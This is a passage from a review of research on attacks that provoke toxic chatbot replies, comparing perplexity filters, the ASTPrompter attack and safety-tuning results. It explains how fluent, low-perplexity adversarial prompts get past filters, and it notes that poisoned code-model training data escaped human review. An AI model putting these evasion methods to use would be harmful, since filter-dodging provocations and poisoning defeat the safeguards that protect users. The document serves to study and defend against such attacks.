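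Poisoned training data for models that write computer code can also escape human review. In a test of *SABER* (2024), an attack on such models, three graduate students looked for poisoned examples. They found 3.17% of those made with SABER, compared with 85.71% and 100% of those made with two older methods. Three readers are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is large.

### A test that would answer the question

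A direct test would show readers a mixture of attacked and ordinary conversations. The two kinds should match in topic and length, and some of the ordinary ones should come from real users, since DialoGPT's own talk may be unusually smooth. The conversations should stop just before the chatbot answers the attack, because a toxic reply would reveal which ones were attacked. A second group could also see the reply, as a moderator investigating a complaint would.

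Readers should not know at first that any of the conversations contain an attack, and they should not learn how many do. The study could begin by asking whether anything in the conversation seemed strange, then ask whether one speaker was trying to make the other say something abusive, and which message gave that impression. It should ask separately whether a machine wrote the message. If readers also rate how certain they are, researchers can calculate hit and false-alarm rates at several certainty cutoffs.

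A separate group of readers should rate the toxicity of the attacking message and of the corresponding message in each ordinary conversation, because asking the same readers about toxicity would tell them what to look for. The ordinary conversations should also include some quarrels without a trigger, so that researchers could compare UTSC-1's messages with ordinary insults of the same toxicity. If readers suspected both equally often, their suspicion would come from the hostility and not the trigger word. Including UAT's gibberish would test whether readers are paying attention, and ToxicBuddy's questions would show whether a low toxicity score makes a message harder to notice.

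The analysis has to allow for differences between readers. In *LLM Roleplay* (2024), participants tried to tell simulated conversations with chatbots from real ones. The study used a statistical model with a separate term for each participant's ability, and recorded the message at which participants made up their minds. The results would apply to people who read logs, but perhaps not to people taking part in a conversation. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) found that people who read transcripts were worse at telling AI from humans than the people who had asked the questions, although the two groups came from different populations.

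Such a study could be small. With 100 readers who each judged four attacked and four ordinary conversations, the 95% interval for d′ would be about ±0.2, or somewhat wider because each reader contributes several answers. That would be narrow enough to distinguish a trigger that readers cannot detect from one as noticeable as the natural triggers of 2020. Each additional attack would need about 400 more judgments.

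## 2023 to 2026: perplexity filters and the search for likely prompts

If only the sender reads a trigger, the main obstacle is a filter. Mehrabi and colleagues didn't run a perplexity filter in 2022, but other researchers did in 2023, after a new gradient search produced gibberish strings that made safety-trained assistants answer requests they would normally refuse. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues write in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) that people don't check the inputs of large language models, so there is little value in hiding an attack from them. Fluency still became a standard concern because a fluent attack can get past a perplexity filter.

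### How a filter sets its limit

Jain and colleagues set the filter's limit at the highest perplexity found in a collection of harmful requests written in plain English. The filter therefore passes all of these requests by design, since it is meant to catch strange strings, not harmful meaning. They also tried splitting each message into stretches of ten tokens and blocking the message if any stretch was above the limit. This helps because a long, normal request can hide a short burst of gibberish by lowering the average perplexity.

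Jain and colleagues tested both filters with five models of about 7 billion parameters. At most 1% of the attacked requests passed the whole-message filter, and none passed the ten-token one. They then ran the filters on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, to count false alarms. The table gives the share of these instructions that each filter blocked.

| Model that computed the perplexity | Whole-message filter | Ten-token filter |
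|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

Jain and colleagues say the filter would drop about one in ten ordinary requests, which they call untenable. They suggest using it to pick out messages for further checks instead.

### Why ordinary messages get blocked

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) looked more closely at the false alarms. They used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 attack prompts from the new search and about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven collections. Nearly 90% of the attack prompts scored above 1,000, and the best single limit was 997. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. Many of these were single words or short phrases, especially ones with code, mathematics,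 misspellings or words from other languages.

One odd token can sharply raise the perplexity of a short message because there are few other tokens to dilute it. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a four-word sentence praising a film, which has a perplexity of 137 under GPT-2. A typo that doubles the last letter raises it to 1,045, above Alon and Kamfonas's limit. Replacing the last word with its opposite raises it only to 237, although this changes the meaning. The paper warns against using perplexity to measure imperceptibility.

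Alon and Kamfonas reduced the problem by training a classifier on a prompt's perplexity and length. Attack prompts are long because the attack string follows a complete request, whereas many ordinary prompts with very high perplexity are short. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes missed attacks more than false alarms, the classifier scored 94.2, compared with 87.2 for a perplexity limit of 1,000. But the classifier missed all 23 human-written attack prompts in the test.

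This correction could let the older chatbot triggers through. A six-token UAT trigger can be the whole message, and a filter that has learned to accept short, strange messages might accept the trigger too.

Most messages from UTSC-1, the strongest of the 2022 methods that build a message around one word, would also have passed a plain perplexity limit of 1,000. Their average perplexity was about 160. If that is the plain average over messages, at most 16% of them scored above 1,000, since a larger share would have pushed the average above 160.

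In 2024, *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* described perplexity as a "de facto constraint" on attacks. Later attacks were fluent enough to make perplexity filters less effective. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy ran a perplexity filter on 3,000 records of fluent prompts, and it flagged none of them.

### Fluent text and likely text

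*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the closest successor to the DialoGPT attacks, also starts from harmless Reddit conversation, using comments that a safety classifier scored as probably safe. An adversary model adds a passage to the comment, a defender model continues from there, and the two alternate for three rounds. In the main experiment, both are copies of Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, in the version without instruction or safety training. Like DialoGPT, this version only continues text.

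The name comes from adaptive stress testing, a technique engineers use on self-driving cars and robots to search for likely failures rather than any failure at all. Hardy and colleagues look for likely prompts because these are harder to filter, more likely to come up in ordinary use, and better examples for training a safer model.

In their terms, a text is fluent if it reads as well-formed language, and likely if the defender would probably produce it at that point in the conversation. The Eiffel Tower question in a chat about tomatoes is fluent but unlikely. The repetitive triggers that He and Glass found for their telephone-call chatbot were probable under their language model but not fluent.

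Human-written prompts from Xu and colleagues' collection of attacks on chatbots had an average log perplexity of 4.28 under Llama (a perplexity of about 72), compared with 3.07 (about 21) for text that an untuned Llama generated. The human prompts were mostly readable, but Llama was unlikely to generate them.

A prompt's low perplexity under the defender model is good evidence that the model could drift into harmful text while continuing its own writing. It is weaker evidence that a user would type that prompt, because people don't write the way the model does.

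### The reward

Hardy and colleagues score each message by adding three terms:

$$R=\alpha\,U(y)+\zeta\,U(x,y)+\frac{\gamma}{n}\log P_{\text{def}}(x\mid h)$$

*h* is the conversation so far, *x* is the adversary's message of *n* tokens and *y* is the defender's reply. U is the probability that a text is unsafe, as estimated by Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that checks text against a list of safety categories. The first term rewards an unsafe reply. The second scores the message and reply together, because two passages that are harmless on their own can be harmful in combination. The third is the average log-probability per token that the defender assigns to the message, which is the negative log perplexity.

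The third term depends on the conversation, unlike the language-model term in UAT-LM. ASTPrompter can do this without a new search for each conversation because it trains a model to write a message that fits the conversation it is given.

The weight γ sets how strongly the reward penalizes improbable text. In the main results it is 0.25, so a message loses a quarter of a point for each additional nat of log perplexity. If each of the harm terms can add at most one point, a message more than eight nats per token less probable than ordinary text always loses more than it can gain. Under GPT-2, the average UAT trigger of 2022 had a log perplexity about twelve nats higher than ordinary DialoGPT conversation, so this reward would rule out gibberish of that kind.

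To train the adversary, the program has it write two messages for the same conversation. The defender replies to each, and the program adjusts the adversary to favor the message with the higher reward. Each of the two conversations then continues with two new messages, so one Reddit comment yields seven comparisons over three rounds. The training method also limits how far the adversary can move from the original Llama, which helps keep its English normal.

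### Results on Llama-3.1 8B

Hardy and colleagues compared ASTPrompter with four other sources of messages: the untuned Llama, a Llama fine-tuned on the openings in RealToxicityPrompts, the human-written prompts, and AdvPrompter, an earlier method that trains a model to write attacks. The last two columns give the share of cases that Llama Guard scored above 0.5.

| Source of the messages | Average log perplexity | Unsafe replies | Message and reply unsafe together |
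|---|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 3.67 | 39.0% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 3.53 | 7.4% | 19.0% |
| AdvPrompter | 4.42 | 5.7% | 13.0% |
| Human-written prompts | 4.28 | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Untuned Llama | 3.07 | 2.6% | 2.0% |

ASTPrompter drew unsafe replies about five times as often as the fine-tuned Llama, the best of the alternatives, and fifteen times as often as the untuned one. Its messages were 0.6 nats per token less probable than the untuned Llama's text, so their perplexity was about 1.8 times as high. Hardy and colleagues call this almost no change. At that rate, a twenty-token message would be about 160,000 times less probable, but a filter that averages over tokens would still have trouble separating the two kinds of text.

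According to the ASTPrompter abstract, the attack succeeds about five times as often with inputs that are 2.1 times as likely, but the two numbers seem to refer to different baselines. The factor of five comes from the comparison with the fine-tuned Llama, whose messages were slightly more probable than ASTPrompter's. The factor of 2.1 matches the comparison with AdvPrompter.

The last column shows that ASTPrompter's messages were often not harmless. In at least 18% of cases, Llama Guard rated the message and reply together as unsafe but not the reply alone, so some of the harm was probably in the message. The adversary often used politics, sex or profanity to steer the conversation. The reward has no term for politeness, and its second term can even favor harmful messages. A content filter would therefore catch these messages more easily than a perplexity filter would.

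Hardy and colleagues also trained adversaries from three other models (Mistral 7B, Qwen 7B and TinyLlama) and tested every adversary against every defender. The outcome depended mostly on the adversary. Replies to the Mistral adversary had average harm scores between 0.66 and 0.76 whichever model was defending, and replies to the TinyLlama adversary scored between 0.06 and 0.07. Hardy and colleagues suspect that Mistral was so effective because its developers had not removed harmful text from its training data. That might explain its success as an adversary, but as a defender Mistral was no easier to provoke than Llama. An untuned model seems to follow the direction of the message it receives, as DialoGPT usually did.

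The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Llama attacked Llama in this experiment, the harm score averaged 0.23, compared with 0.43 in the main results. The log perplexity was also lower, at 3.17, so the researchers may have given more weight to probability. They ran the main experiment only once.

### Two findings about perplexity

Hardy and colleagues sorted the messages by perplexity and found that low-perplexity messages succeeded more often, both for their own method and for the others. They also varied γ, which sets the penalty on improbable text, from 0 to 1. The smaller the penalty, the more often the adversary succeeded and the higher its perplexity became. It seems odd that training for success alone produces less probable messages when more probable ones succeed more often.

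The two findings are compatible because one describes typical messages and the other describes the messages a search finds. Suppose an adversary can choose from 100 probable messages, which draw an unsafe reply 10% of the time on average and 50% at best, and a million improbable strings, which do so 1% of the time on average and 80% at best. A random probable message is ten times as likely to succeed as a random improbable one, but a search for success alone would end at the improbable string that works 80% of the time. Improbable strings far outnumber probable ones, so the most successful ones are usually improbable.

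Low-perplexity messages may also succeed more often partly because of what came before them. By the third round, the conversation may already have turned harmful, which makes further harmful text likely. The adversary's next message then has low perplexity, and the defender's reply is likely to be unsafe whatever that message contains. Comparing only first-round messages would remove this effect.

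### Training GPT-2 on the attacks

Hardy and colleagues also used ASTPrompter's output to make another model safer. They paired each passage from the trained adversary with one that an untuned model had written for the same Reddit comment. Then they trained GPT-2, which had no safety training, to prefer the untuned model's passage.

They tested the result on messages from the TinyLlama adversary, starting from two sets of harm-provoking prompts. The average harm score of GPT-2's replies fell from 0.082 to 0.046 on one set and from 0.160 to 0.076 on the other. The score for the message and reply together fell by a much smaller proportion, from 0.239 to 0.204 and from 0.494 to 0.436, presumably because the adversary's messages were as harmful as before.

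Hardy and colleagues call this a preliminary test. It doesn't show whether GPT-2 writes as well as before, or whether the training would help against a different kind of attack. The researchers also did not train a second GPT-2 on high-perplexity attacks, so it is unclear whether low-perplexity examples are better for training than other harmful examples.

### One judge and no human readers

Llama Guard supplied the reward during training and also judged the results, so the adversary might have learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes. Mehrabi and colleagues had other classifiers and crowd workers judge the replies, but ASTPrompter's results have no such check. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that Llama Guard classifies only the text, while harm can also depend on who is speaking and who is reading.

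"Unsafe" is also a broader category than "toxic" and can include sexual or violent fiction, so the 39.0% is not directly comparable with the share of abusive replies in the DialoGPT experiments. No one asked people whether the messages seemed natural or suspicious, so low perplexity is the only evidence that they would go unnoticed.

### Safety training changes the rates

Most people who use a chatbot today use a model with instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests and, usually, to avoid abuse. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, measured how this affects toxicity by giving models sentence openings like those in RealToxicityPrompts and scoring the continuations with Perspective API. The table gives their "toxicity probability", which they describe as an average toxicity score expressed as a percentage.

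| Model | After harmless openings | After toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, untuned | 20.33% | 98.75% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 2.58% | 62.79% |
| Mistral 7B, untuned | 21.67% | 99.50% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 4.67% | 79.26% |

Hardy and colleagues attacked the untuned Llama. Its tuned version scored about an eighth as high after harmless openings, so ASTPrompter would probably draw far fewer unsafe replies from the tuned version. But this test didn't include attacks, so it can't show how much of the 39.0% would remain.

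Tuned models of this size still often give toxic replies to prompts on sensitive subjects. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) tested four of them with prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. Between 34% and 40% of each model's replies were toxic, and the rate for the same tuned Llama was 39.5%.

Retraining a well-behaved model for another purpose can also undo some of the protection. Developers often retrain instruction-tuned models to reason step by step, and *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after this change, using toxic openings and a neutral instruction. The average toxicity score was 17.72% before retraining, 41.93% after training on examples of reasoning, and 31.37% after reinforcement learning that rewarded good reasoning. An explicit instruction to avoid toxic language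 hardly helped the models trained on examples, which still scored 40.89%.

Larger assistants do better when a message merely invites hostility. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used 42 such prompts, and a language model rated how non-toxic the replies were from 0 to 100. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 89 and Qwen3.6-27B averaged 92. But when Llama was also instructed to be insulting, its average fell to about 20.

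### What still applies from the DialoGPT period

The success rates of the 2022 attacks do not carry over to current assistants. Grok, which answers people in public threads on X, is the closest comparison to Tay, Microsoft's discontinued Twitter bot. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected 182,707 threads from March to October 2025. Detoxify, a set of classifiers from the makers of Toxic-bert, flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%), none of which was a threat or an attack on someone's identity. The researchers treat this rate as a lower bound because the platform may have deleted the worst replies before they collected the data.

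The connection between hostile messages and hostile replies carries over, but at a much lower rate. Three annotators read the flagged exchanges and found that Grok was rarely toxic without prompting. Users had typically asked it to play a character, or had sworn at it and got a reply in the same style. Both kinds of message are fluent, and a request to play a character can also be polite, so neither a perplexity filter nor a toxicity check on the incoming message would reliably stop them.

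Open abuse now often leads an assistant to withdraw. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight assistants a harmless task, then insulted them more and more severely over five turns. By the last turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro had ended its help unconditionally in 24 of 48 conversations and GPT-5.6 Sol in 15. Claude Fable 5 never did, but in 42 conversations it stepped back and offered to resume. Grok 4.5 was still working on a task in 44. The researchers did not score the replies for toxicity, so the results don't show how often an assistant insulted the user back. They also used openly abusive messages, not harmless-looking ones.

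Research on natural universal triggers has continued mainly on text classifiers. The 2026 attack by Arockiaraj and colleagues, which combines perplexity with grammatical patterns, targets a program that labels film reviews. It lowered the program's accuracy on negative reviews from 89% to 12%, compared with 9% for Wallace and colleagues' original search, so the more readable triggers were almost as effective. But many of the new triggers are strong words of praise or contempt, the kind that Song and colleagues had excluded in 2020.

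No published study appears to have tested ToxicBuddy's questions, or similar harmless-looking provocations, on the leading assistants of 2026. The low rates for harmless openings and for Grok suggest that few of these messages would get abusive replies. The evidence that fluent, polite messages can reliably elicit toxic replies still comes almost entirely from models with little or no safety training.
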